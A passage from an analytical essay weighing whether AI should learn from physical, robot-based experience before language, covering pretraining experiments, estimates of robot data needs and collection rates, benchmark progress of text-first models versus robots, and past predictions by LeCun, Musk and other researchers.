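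It isn't yet clear why the training helps. In the small networks, shuffling the training sequences removed the benefit, so the order of the symbols matters and not just their frequency. But Jiang and colleagues found that attention layers carried most of the benefit for code, while other layers mattered more for ordinary language. This doesn't fit well with the results from automata.

A study by Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026, *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*) gives reason for caution. They trained small models on artificial grammars, automata, piano music or protein sequences, and then on a modest amount of English, Dutch and Chinese. Music and grammars worked best, and in the best cases the models reached the usual error with about 60% of the usual tokens. Even random numbers helped slightly, which suggests that part of the effect is just a better starting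 point for training. None of these benefits carried over reliably to tests of grammar, reading and knowledge. Starting with English Wikipedia worked much better than any of the other options, and was the only one that clearly improved the test scores.

This last result seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found that automata beat extra text. The total amount of text the models had may explain the difference. When text is scarce, an encyclopedia supplies words and facts that the model would otherwise lack. Another billion or so tokens adds little to a model that already has tens of billions, and practice at finding rules may help it more.

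Jiang and colleagues compare their method to infants playing with stacking blocks before they learn to reason. The comparison resembles the developmental argument for a body, but their "blocks" are brackets and lists, not physical objects. The experiments support training on something before language. If anything, they make it harder to show that this earlier training has to be physical. Suppose a company trains a model on robot recordings and then on text, and its perplexity on text drops by 5%. Training on cellular automata first can do that too, so the company would have to show that the robot recordings worked better than an equal amount of automata data.

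Robot recordings might not improve a model's language or reasoning. If Lee and colleagues are right, automata help because each sequence follows a new rule, whereas gravity stays the same from one recording to the next. Objects do vary in weight, stiffness and friction, so a robot constantly has new things to work out, but an hour of folding boxes may still offer less variety than a few thousand random automata. Robot recordings could, however, teach a model that wet glass is slippery, which automata won't. The benefit would then depend on whether the model needs that knowledge for any of the tasks it does in words.

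### Words from a toddler's camera

Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) have come closest to building a model that learns language as a child does. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at various times between the ages of six and 25 months, together with transcripts of what people said. Part of the network first learned from the video without any words. They then trained the model to match each spoken phrase with the images from the same moment.

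The researchers tested the model by giving it a word such as "ball" or "car" and four images from the child's recordings. It picked the matching image 62% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. So a network can learn to recognise some common objects and their names from a small part of one child's experience, learning vision first and words second. This fits Harnad's account of how elementary words get their meaning.

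This result falls well short of supporting the robot-first claim. The camera recorded what the child looked at but not the child's muscle movements, and the model could control neither. The test covered only 22 kinds of object and required matching nouns to pictures, which isn't general reasoning.

Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas (2023) asked more directly whether pictures help a model learn what words mean. They trained language models on different amounts of text, with and without images, and tested their knowledge of similarities and relations between words. Images made learning more efficient, but almost only when there was little text. Images and text seemed to teach somewhat different things about words, and the researchers thought existing methods made poor use of the images.

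BabyLM, a yearly competition, has tested the same idea more widely. Entrants train language models on no more than about 100 million words, roughly what a person has heard by early adolescence. In 2024 the organisers added a category in which half the words came with images, and provided their own models for comparison. They reported that no entry beat those models. That may reflect the methods people tried more than what models can learn from images. Veitsman and colleagues entered the 2026 competition, where their structured data lowered prediction error much more reliably than it improved test scores.

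The studies of word learning suggest that sensory experience helps most when a learner has encountered few words. Toddlers are in this position, and so might be models trained on a language with little written text. Models already trained on trillions of English words have much less to gain, at least in learning what those words mean.

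## How fast can physical experience be collected?

A robot-first developer would need a great deal of physical interaction data, and most of it does not exist yet. The shortage looks worse when measured in hours than in bytes, because the existing physical data takes up many bytes but covers very few hours.

### What a four-year-old has seen

Yann LeCun often defends learning from the senses with a multiplication. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and each eye has about a million optic nerve fibres. In the version that Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, copied from one of LeCun's posts, each fibre carries 10 bytes a second:

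$$16{,}000\times 3{,}600\times 2{,}000{,}000\times 10\approx 1.2\times 10^{15}\text{ bytes}$$

A large language model in 2024 was trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens. LeCun counted two bytes per token, for a total of $2\times 10^{13}$ bytes (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). The child had therefore received more than 50 times as much data as the model, although a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read the model's training text.

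LeCun has since changed both figures. Gamble, whose firm invests in LeCun's company, AMI Labs, reports in *AI for the Real World* that LeCun now allows one byte per second for each fibre, which reduces the child's total to about $10^{14}$ bytes. The amount of text has grown, and LeCun now puts it at about $10^{14}$ bytes too, or 400,000 years of reading, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. The child's total was fifty times the text total and is now about equal to it. The lower rate is probably more accurate. Kristin Koch and colleagues (2006) recorded the signals leaving guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends roughly 10 million bits a second, a little over a byte per fibre.

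Equal numbers of bytes don't contain equal amounts of information, though. If a child stares at a glass on a table for a minute, the optic nerves carry as many bytes in the last second as in the first, but the last second adds almost no new information. Text is much less repetitive, because the writer has left out nearly everything there was to see. Lex Fridman put this objection to LeCun, suggesting that language is so compressed that it might hold enough information to build a model of the physical world. LeCun replied that people do much of their thinking without words, for example when they imagine how a bottle would look turned on its side. He added that intelligence has to be grounded in some reality, but that it could be a simulated one.

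LeCun also considers the redundancy of video an advantage, because a model that learns by predicting one part of its data from another needs those parts to be related. It would learn nothing from random noise. But too much redundancy lets a model predict most of the next frame by copying the last one, without learning much. Models have so far learned less from a byte of video than from a byte of text. LeCun, who had worked on learning from video by prediction for at least ten years, says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that it has proved much harder than learning from text.

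Robotics would have no shortage of data if bytes were the right measure. Generalist wrote in November 2025 that it had compressed dozens of petabytes of data. Even 24 petabytes would be 240 times LeCun's latest figure for the text.

Jacob Cannell makes a more careful version of the argument, in which people learn in two stages. In their first few years they take in about $10^{15}$ bits of sensory data (about $10^{14}$ bytes, the same as LeCun's newer figure), most of it of low value. Over the next few decades they take in about $10^{10}$ bits of language, which is 100,000 times less but carefully selected from what humanity has written down. Cannell thinks the sensory stage is part of the reason people learn so much from so few words, and he expects general AI to need a similar curriculum, with sensory data first.

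This is one of the few versions of the argument in which the order matters, but Cannell's own comparison with animals weakens it. An animal with a brain and lifespan like ours would get the whole sensory stage but no language, and he thinks the lack of language explains much of the difference between animal and human intelligence. If he is right, much of human intelligence must come from the small second stage. Cannell also cites Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two and became a writer, as evidence that the first stage has limited importance.

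### The 100,000-year gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. He credits the conversion from data to time to Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. The largest set of recordings from remotely operated robots amounted to about one year of data, which many people and robots working at the same time had collected in less than a year. At that rate, he writes, a robot with as much training data as ChatGPT will be ready in 100,000 years.

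Goldberg argues that developers can't simply repeat with robots what they did with text. He doesn't expect anyone to wait that long. But the number depends on the hard-to-defend assumption that a robot needs as many hours of handling things as a person would need to read the text. In an hour, a person reads about 15,000 words of mostly new text, while a robot might fold one towel 30 times.

Children's learning suggests that the true requirement could be far lower. The four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours, less than two years in total, are enough to learn to pick up a glass. Generalist's 500,000 hours are 31 times as many. But a child inherits much that a new model lacks, so the child's figure is closer to a lower limit than an estimate. Goldberg thinks the true requirement is higher. In a UC Berkeley News interview, republished by The Robot Report as *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as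 fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he said that training robots is more complex than training language models and will need much more data.

The calculation also counts only data that pairs video with a robot's own commands. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, which would close a third of the gap if it counted. Generalist's recordings come mainly from people rather than robots, so on a strict reading they wouldn't count either.

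Suppose they do count. A hundred thousand years is about 876 million hours. In November 2025, Generalist reported that it was collecting over 10,000 new hours a week, or 520,000 a year. At a steady rate, it would need about 1,700 years to reach the target. If the amount it collects each year doubles every year, the total after $n$ years is

$$520{,}000\times(2^n-1)$$

which reaches 876 million in about 11 years. The table gives the waiting time for other targets and another rate of growth, always starting from 520,000 hours in the first year:

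| Recordings needed | Steady rate | Rate doubles every two years | Rate doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 17 years | 6 years | 4 years |
| 10,000 years | 170 years | 12 years | 7 years |
| 100,000 years | 1,700 years | 19 years | 11 years |
| 1,000,000 years | 17,000 years | 26 years | 14 years |

Nobody knows the right target, but this matters little if collection grows quickly, because needing ten times as much data would add only three or four years. At a constant rate, collection would take ten times as long. Fast growth also reduces the effect of smaller doubts about Goldberg's figure. If his years consist of eight-hour days, as LeCun's do, the target falls to 292 million hours, and collection that doubles every year would reach it in nine years instead of 11.

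Generalist said in November that its rate of collection was accelerating, but its totals show little sign of that. They rose from 270,000 hours in November to a little over 500,000 by April 2026, or about 10,500 hours a week. At that rate, the wait would be 1,600 years. The totals are imprecise, because "over 500,000" could mean considerably more, and in November the company may have had recordings that it hadn't yet used for training. Even so, they are poor evidence for a yearly doubling.

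Doubling every year would also become a very large undertaking. In the eleventh year alone, collectors would have to record 532 million hours, which is full-time work for about 256,000 people. If each recorded hour cost $20 in wages and equipment (an invented figure), the full 876 million hours would cost $17.5 billion. That is about 17 times the $1 billion that LeCun reportedly raised to start his company, but an industry that believed the data would work could conceivably spend that much.

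Training a model on 100,000 years of recordings would then take 40 years on Generalist's system for GEN-0, which could process 6.85 years of recordings per day. More computers would shorten the training, but the only way to speed up the recording is to have more people or robots doing it at once.

### Where the hours could come from

Developers have several sources of physical data, and the cheap ones tend to lack what a robot most needs:

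| Source | Scale | Main cost | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots under remote control | About a year in the largest set by August 2025 | Robots and skilled operators | Variety |
| Handheld grippers and wearables | Over 500,000 hours at one company | People's time, inexpensive devices | The robot's own body |
| First-person human video | Potentially billions of hours | Cameras and captions | Force, touch, exact movements |
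| Video already online | 35,000 years on YouTube | Finding and cleaning it | The same, and usually the wearer's viewpoint |
| Simulation | As much as computers can run | Computing, building the scenes | Accurate contact and friction |
| Generated worlds | As much as computers can run | Computing | Any guarantee that the physics is right |
| Robots learning in use | 22 years' worth at one company | Little extra, if customers pay for the work | Variety of tasks |

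Recordings from robots under remote control are the most directly useful, because they contain the exact position of every joint along with the video, but they are also the slowest to make. An operator has to choose every movement, which Goldberg compares to puppeteering, and eight hours of this tedious work produce at most eight hours of data. The roboticist Jun Jin mentions 40 training centres that local governments in Shanghai have funded to ease the shortage of data. Jang objects that money won't fix the lack of variety, since operators record in controlled settings and demonstrate only what researchers think to ask for.

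Handheld grippers collect data without a robot, so a company can send thousands of cheap devices to homes and bakeries instead of a few expensive machines. That is how Generalist got so far ahead of the groups Goldberg was counting. Jang thinks this approach will run into limits too, because people still have to perform tasks on purpose with special equipment, and developers have to calibrate the recordings for a particular robot.

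Jang prefers video from cameras that people wear while they go about their lives. Eight billion people, awake for 16 hours a day, live through 128 billion waking hours daily, so humanity accumulates Goldberg's 876 million hours in about ten minutes. Jang expects someone to train a model on 100 million hours, or about 150 human lifetimes, within the next few years, and smart glasses could eventually make such video a by-product of ordinary life. For now, better recording equipment makes the work less natural, until it resembles using the handheld grippers he wanted to get away from.

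A video of someone lifting a wet glass shows how the fingers close but not how hard they squeeze. Goldberg doesn't expect anyone to solve the problem of recovering precise finger movements from flat video in the foreseeable future. Jang hopes to avoid that problem by training a model to predict how the scene will change, then using a small amount of robot data to teach it the movements, and perhaps touch and force as well. His evidence is DreamZero, the world-action model, which already had a vast amount of video and improved after 10 to 20 minutes more. The improvement depended on similar camera viewpoints, such as from the robot's wrist and the person's, and a test with so little added video can't show whether 100 million hours would make a robot precise.

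Simulation would end the shortage if it were accurate enough, since a developer can run thousands of simulated robots at once. Goldberg says it already works well for flying, walking and even backflips. It works badly for handling objects, which involves tiny areas of contact, materials that bend slightly, and friction that varies with scratches too small to see. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Jang and his colleagues have used video generators to produce training data for robots, and a generator can supply rare situations that nobody would want to stage. But generated worlds are even less accurate than simulations. In the physics tests, generated objects fell at the wrong rate, and a robot that practised with such objects would learn to catch things at the wrong moment.

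Goldberg favours robots that collect data while they work for paying customers. Parcel-sorting machines from Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, sorted more than 100 million parcels over four years and recorded 22 years of data, or about seven seconds of data per parcel. They still drop a package a few times an hour, and a person has to help. Waymo's taxis also collect data as they work. Both companies combine learned models with conventional engineering, such as hand-written geometry for planning movements, because a machine has to be reliable before anyone will buy it and let it collect data.

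This avoids a circular problem. General-purpose robots would collect varied data, but nobody can build them without having that data first. Goldberg proposes moving from one task to a similar one, as Ambi did when it went from sorting parcels to stacking them. The data is cheap and exactly matches the robot, but 22 years of parcel data include very few examples of handling objects such as wine glasses. A developer who wants general experience would need many such businesses, and each one takes years to establish.

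### An hour on one robot and an hour on another

A book is equally useful to every language model, but a recording from one robot may not be much use to another. Jang gives the example of picking up a credit card from a table. A robot with a human-like hand can slide a fingertip under the edge. A robot with a simple two-sided gripper has to push the card to the edge of the table and clamp it there. A thousand hours of recordings of the first technique would teach the second robot something about cards and tables, but not the movement it needs.

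In a May 2026 talk, *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*, Jin, of the University of Alberta, argues against copying the recipe for language models. The argument centres on seven things that vary between recordings: the objects, the scene, the robot's body, its gripper or tool, the task, the wording of the instruction, and physical properties such as friction. A small change in any of them can turn a familiar task into one the robot has never practised. Text also contains new subjects and phrases, but they always take the form of the same kind of tokens. Jin writes in the written version that a trillion tokens of language and a trillion tokens of physical interaction "are not equivalent".

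Physical experience is also slower to collect than text for practical reasons. A developer can copy a million books overnight and show a model the same page as often as necessary. A robot that drops a glass has to wait until someone sweeps the floor and fetches another one, and the fall may have damaged the gripper. Mistakes are among the most informative things a robot could record, but they also take the most time and cause the most damage.

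Jin accepts that pretraining helps but argues that no fixed set of recordings will be enough, because the physical world is too large and changes too much. He also doubts that further training for each customer would solve the problem, since a company would need to send engineers to collect new data and adjust the model every time. He thinks robots should instead keep learning from their own work, which he calls "experience scaling". He doesn't measure this experience in hours, because a single failure, followed by a person's correction and a successful recovery, may teach a robot much more than ten thousand easy successes.

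Two experiments from Jin's own group illustrate the limits he has in mind. In one, the researchers took a robot controller trained to grasp objects and tried to steer the arm around unfamiliar obstacles. Gentle steering didn't move the arm far enough, and strong steering pushed it into movements unlike any the controller had learned. Their method for avoiding this problem worked better, but it still couldn't supply types of movement missing from the original training. In the other, they used recordings of everyday human activities to prepare a robot for surgical tasks. This helped when the everyday and surgical tasks involved similar movements, but gave little or no benefit otherwise.

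Both experiments used small models, as Jin acknowledges, and one would expect small models to fail this way. Larger ones might find similarities that his missed. Generalist believes this is already happening and treats the data shortage as temporary. Its November 2025 announcement has a section headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The best support for this view is GEN-1, which learned from people and then needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. If data from different bodies combined as badly as Jin's list suggests, half a million hours of recordings of human hands should have been much less useful to a robot.

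But Generalist's slogan answers a narrower objection than Jin's. The company has shown that it can collect a lot of data and that the data transfers to robots, but not that the collection will ever be complete. The hour of new recordings for each task is a small version of the continued learning that Jin says robots will always need. Generalist also reports that the quality and variety of its recordings matter more than their number, which fits Jin's view that hours are a poor unit. On that view, no total, including 876 million hours, would mark the point at which a robot has had enough experience.

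Jin's argument weakens the case for the robot-first route more than the text-first one. A robot-first developer has to collect a lot of physical experience at the beginning, when it's hardest to know which experiences will matter. If robots have to go on learning wherever they work, a text-first developer can start with existing text and record only the experience the robot turns out to lack. Researchers could measure how much that is with a fairly simple trial. They would give a pretrained robot a series of tasks unlike anything in its recordings, in kitchens it has never entered, and measure how many minutes of new experience each task takes. Generalist's optimism would be justified if the minutes per task kept falling as the company added to its collection. If they levelled off at an hour, every new kind of work would need another hour of recording on every type of robot that has to do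 it.

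## Which route has progressed faster so far?

Since 2023, text-first systems have improved much faster at computer work than robots have at physical work. This is only weak evidence against the robot-first route, because most of the leading robots are also text-first. π0.7 started from Gemma3, and Google DeepMind builds its robot controllers on Gemini. Generalist is the main exception. The slow progress in robotics may therefore be due more to the difficulty of physical work than to the order of training.

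### A working week of software

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR fits a curve to the model's results. If a task takes a person $t$ minutes, the model's chance of success is

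$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half. The horizon measures how much human work a task represents, so a model with a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 12 hours.

METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 3.5 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The Opus 4.6 estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. In January, Cotra had guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

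In November, METR published a new version with longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week means a horizon of 40 hours, it is nearly 700 times GPT-4's.

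Models do much worse on ordinary work than these numbers suggest. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of its internal research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). So they reach 50% success at about three hours, not 40. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. Some of this gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and someone who knows the particular field may be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three or four times.

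Judgement is another weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Within a year, however, the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Text-first systems have advanced quickly, but judging them by time horizons alone would overestimate their progress.

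### Hard proofs and unfamiliar games

Progress in mathematics has been even faster. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult math problems. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% for the model of that name. Epoch had corrected many faulty problems in between, so the two scores come from slightly different tests, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise.

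On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that specialists in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, certified all 17 million lines the next day. Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This is strong evidence against the view that a system needs a body to contribute to mathematics at the highest level, though fewer people ever held that view about mathematics than about kitchen work.

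ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant to physical experience, because it tests whether a system can learn how a new world works by acting in it. Its turn-based puzzle games come with no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% for Astra in September, measured with the same setup for all companies' models.

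Astra wrote down the rules of each game in its own logical shorthand and used them to plan. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. A text-first system can evidently build a world model of an unfamiliar place by experimenting there, as work by Lampinen and colleagues suggested it might.

Some of the apparent progress on this test came from letting models remember what they had done. Astra scored 99.9% with a setup that preserves its reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level under the official setup. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories. The earliest scores probably understated how well models could work out rules.

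The games are also much easier to act in than a kitchen. The player sees a clean grid, and nothing moves until the player does. In a kitchen, a slipping glass can fall while the robot is still computing what to do.

### Thirteen hours of espresso

Robots have improved too, but it's harder to say how quickly because their developers keep changing the test. In the 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, robots had an hour to complete eight tasks, including opening a door and turning a valve, while people supervised them remotely. Several robots fell over at the door, and three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks.

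By April 2025, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. After training in about 100 different homes, it did nearly as well as a version that had trained in the test home. In November, the company reported that a successor, which also learned from its own attempts and people's corrections, had made espresso drinks for 13 hours. This was an impressive test of reliability, but it consisted of repeating a task that takes a few minutes, whereas each of METR's 12-hour tasks is a single 12-hour job.

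A month later, Physical Intelligence attempted a set of challenges that the roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed as an Olympics for household robots. After the company trained its controller further on each task, its robots went through a self-closing door, used a key and washed a greasy pan. In trials the company ran itself, they earned gold in three of Holson's five events but succeeded in only about half of their attempts overall.

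Independent tests have shown weaker results. In 2025, Fei-Fei Li's laboratory at Stanford ran a competition on its BEHAVIOR benchmark, with 50 long household tasks in a simulator. Entrants received 10,000 recorded demonstrations. The winning team scored 26%, even with credit for partly finished tasks. It had built its system on π0.5, so the best entry was text-first.

Factories are easier for robots than homes because the same parts arrive in the same places. Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, says its machines loaded more than 90,000 parts during 1,250 hours of work at a BMW plant, or 72 an hour. More recently, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. At Figure's pace, that rate would still mean about three failures an hour that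 someone has to correct.

The table sets the two kinds of work side by side:

| Date | Computer work | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 has a software horizon of 3.5 minutes | Google's RT-2 turns a VLM into a robot controller |
| Spring and summer 2025 | Best FrontierMath Tier 4 score is about 5% | π0.5 tidies unfamiliar homes |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of about 5 hours | Robot makes espresso for 13 hours; BEHAVIOR winner scores 26% |
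| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 reaches about 12 hours; best ARC-AGI-3 score is 0.50% | GEN-1 reaches 99% on tasks it has trained on |
| August and September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 and 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | GEN-1.5 succeeds 59% of the time after one demonstration |
| Late 2026 | Models complete software tasks of about a working week | Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorts car parts with 96% success |

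The computer column contains repeated measurements on roughly the same tests. Almost every row of the physical column uses a new test, so nobody can calculate a rate of improvement from it. METR made one of the few attempts to use a common unit in 2025, when it compared time horizons in several fields. In that comparison, the distance that Tesla's driving software covered between interventions had been doubling only about every 20 months. The figure covers one company's cars and relies on data from volunteers, but it agrees with the general impression that machines are improving more slowly at physical work.

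OpenAI once pursued both kinds of work at the same time. In 2019 it published GPT-2, a text model, and a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube. The hand's controller learned without any language, from the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice, while a conventional program worked out which face to turn. The hand could finish an ordinary scramble 60% of the time and the hardest ones 20%. GPT-3 followed in 2020. After a few years' work on text, OpenAI had a system that could attempt almost any task in writing, while the hand could do only one task with one object. The company closed its robotics team in 2021, and co-founder Wojciech Zaremba explained that other fields had much more data.

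### Predictions that text would not be enough

LeCun made an unusually specific prediction to Lex Fridman in January 2022. He believed that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this. About a year later, GPT-3.5 could answer the question. By then people had discussed his example online, but chatbots also answered similar questions about other objects. LeCun may have been right that nobody had written the fact down explicitly, but a model can infer it from sentences about trays, trolleys and spilled drinks.

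Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar prediction in 2020. They imagined an octopus that learns English by listening to messages on an undersea cable and has never seen the things the messages describe. They argued that it could keep up small talk but couldn't help someone who wrote that a bear was attacking and asked what to do with two sticks. Language models soon gave sensible advice about bears and sticks. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller's larger claim, that a system that learns only from text doesn't understand what it writes, because they didn't define understanding by the quality of the advice.

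LeCun's argument about accumulating errors has also aged badly. In 2023 he suggested that if a model has a probability $e$ of going wrong at each token, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens stays correct is

$$(1-e)^n$$

Under the formula, the chance that an answer is right falls quickly as the answer gets longer. With one error in a thousand tokens, an answer of 10,000 tokens would have less than one chance in 20,000 of being right. For an agent to write a million tokens during a long programming task and succeed half the time, it would have to make fewer than one error in a million tokens, and no model has an error rate that low. The formula assumes that one mistake ruins everything, but an agent can run its code, see that it fails and fix it, just as people correct their mistakes when they write books.

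His claims about robots have held up much better. He often points out that a ten-year-old can clear a table and load the dishwasher without practice, and that no machine can. Robots can now do parts of this in unfamiliar kitchens, but no published result shows one doing the whole job reliably wherever it is put. Video models also fail to predict how things fall, which supports his view that learning physics is hard but counts against his preferred kind of data more than against text.

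Two other predictions can't count for either side yet. Jacob Browning and LeCun wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. They didn't say what would count as approximating it, and hardly any frontier model is trained on language alone, so the claim can't be refuted. In March 2023 LeCun predicted that within five years nobody sensible would use models that generate one token after another. For him to be right, opinion would have to change fairly quickly, by March 2028.

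### Predictions that useful robots were close

Optimists about robots have been disappointed for longer. Moravec, who explained why perception and movement are hard, still expected person-sized robots that could dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish by 2010. In 2024 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have useful humanoid robots working in its own factories the following year. In January 2026 he told investors that they were not yet doing much work there.

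Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in January 2025 that the "ChatGPT moment" for general robotics was just around the corner, and a year later that it had arrived. His claim is hard to disprove. If he meant that researchers had found a promising general method, he may be right. But ChatGPT reached about 100 million people within two months, and no general-purpose robot has spread anywhere near that fast.

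Brooks has been more cautious than the manufacturers, and his predictions about robots have been much closer to what happened. In a 2018 list of dated predictions, he said that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot able to get around almost any American home, including steps and clutter, before 2026, and that an affordable product would arrive no earlier than 2035. π0.5 worked in unfamiliar homes in 2025, but it was on wheels and couldn't climb stairs, so his first prediction held. Anyone who also assumed that progress in language models had to wait for robots, however, would have been badly surprised.

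### Where the two sides stand

LeCun has not changed his mind, and his company, AMI Labs, is building world models that learn from video and other sensory data.

Richard Sutton raised a different objection in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. He said that language models learn to imitate what people would say and have no goal in the world against which their answers could be judged right or wrong. He thought that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and he called language a small "veneer", the word Moravec used for reasoning. But he objects to imitation, so AlphaProof would satisfy him better than a robot that copies recorded movements.

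Fei-Fei Li, who co-founded World Labs, argued in a November 2025 essay that current language models lack spatial intelligence, the ability to understand and act in three-dimensional space, and called them "wordsmiths in the dark". Her proposed world models would still take in text, along with images and actions, so she isn't asking developers to start again without language.

Others expect text-first systems to make progress in robotics later. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a powerful AI need not have a body, since it could operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer and perhaps design better ones. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, also has AI automate its own research first and build robots afterwards. Neither prediction has had a fair test yet. Models that can prove theorems and master unfamiliar games have not so far produced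 a robot that can reliably wash dishes.

### What money and choice of tests explain

Text-first developers have had far more money to spend. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in 2025, while Physical Intelligence, one of the best-funded robotics start-ups, raised $600 million later that year. OpenAI also reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. That comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, enough to pay for 30,000 hours of physical recordings at the previous section's invented price of $20 an hour.

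Whether we should correct for text's advantages in funding and data depends on the question. Investors favoured text partly because it produced results early, which it did because people had already written the data. Both advantages belong in a forecast of which route will get to general AI first in practice. But they make it harder to judge which kind of experience teaches a machine more, because nobody knows what a robot-first company would have built by now with OpenAI's budget.

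The winning systems also learned from much more than text. OpenAI credits Astra to reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and the model works from images of the screen when it operates a computer. Its successes are evidence for starting with text and then learning by acting in software, not for learning from text alone. Silver and Sutton could claim them, with some justification, as support for learning from experience.

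The choice of tests also affects the comparison. All three main measures of text-first progress run inside a computer, which can check a proof or run a program thousands of times overnight. Companies can therefore use reinforcement learning to train models on very similar tasks, and progress is fastest on tasks that are easiest to check. Robots take longer to train because someone has to put objects such as cups back between attempts. The two routes' results are also hard to compare directly, because GEN-1.5 couldn't attempt FrontierMath and Astra's scores don't measure how well it would handle a wet glass.

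A fairer comparison would give a text-first and a robot-first developer the same budget, then test both systems every six months on the same tasks, half of them desk work and half kitchen work. The desk results would be more interesting, because everyone expects a robot-first system to be decent in a kitchen. Its supporters also expect it to catch up on desk work, but no robot-first system has yet begun to do so.

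## Could industrial robots and vehicles lead to superintelligence?

Some owners of large robot and vehicle businesses claim that their machines will help bring about superintelligence, which usually means AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. A fleet could help by recording training data, earning money for more machines and research, or running experiments and building hardware. A company could succeed at one of these without the others. Only the argument about training data has much to do with whether a model should learn from physical experience before language.

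### What Musk and SoftBank claim

On 4 March 2026, Elon Musk predicted that several companies would develop AGI, that Tesla would be one of them, and that it would "probably" be the first to do so in "humanoid/atom-shaping form", according to Ekpotu (2026), in *Elon Musk*. The last part would still be true if another company developed general AI in a data centre and Tesla was then the first to put such a system into a humanoid robot. Electrek's *Musk claims Tesla will ‘make AGI’ after years of wrong AI predictions* (2026) points out that Musk has missed similar predictions for years. In April 2024, for example, he expected AI to be smarter than the smartest person within two years.

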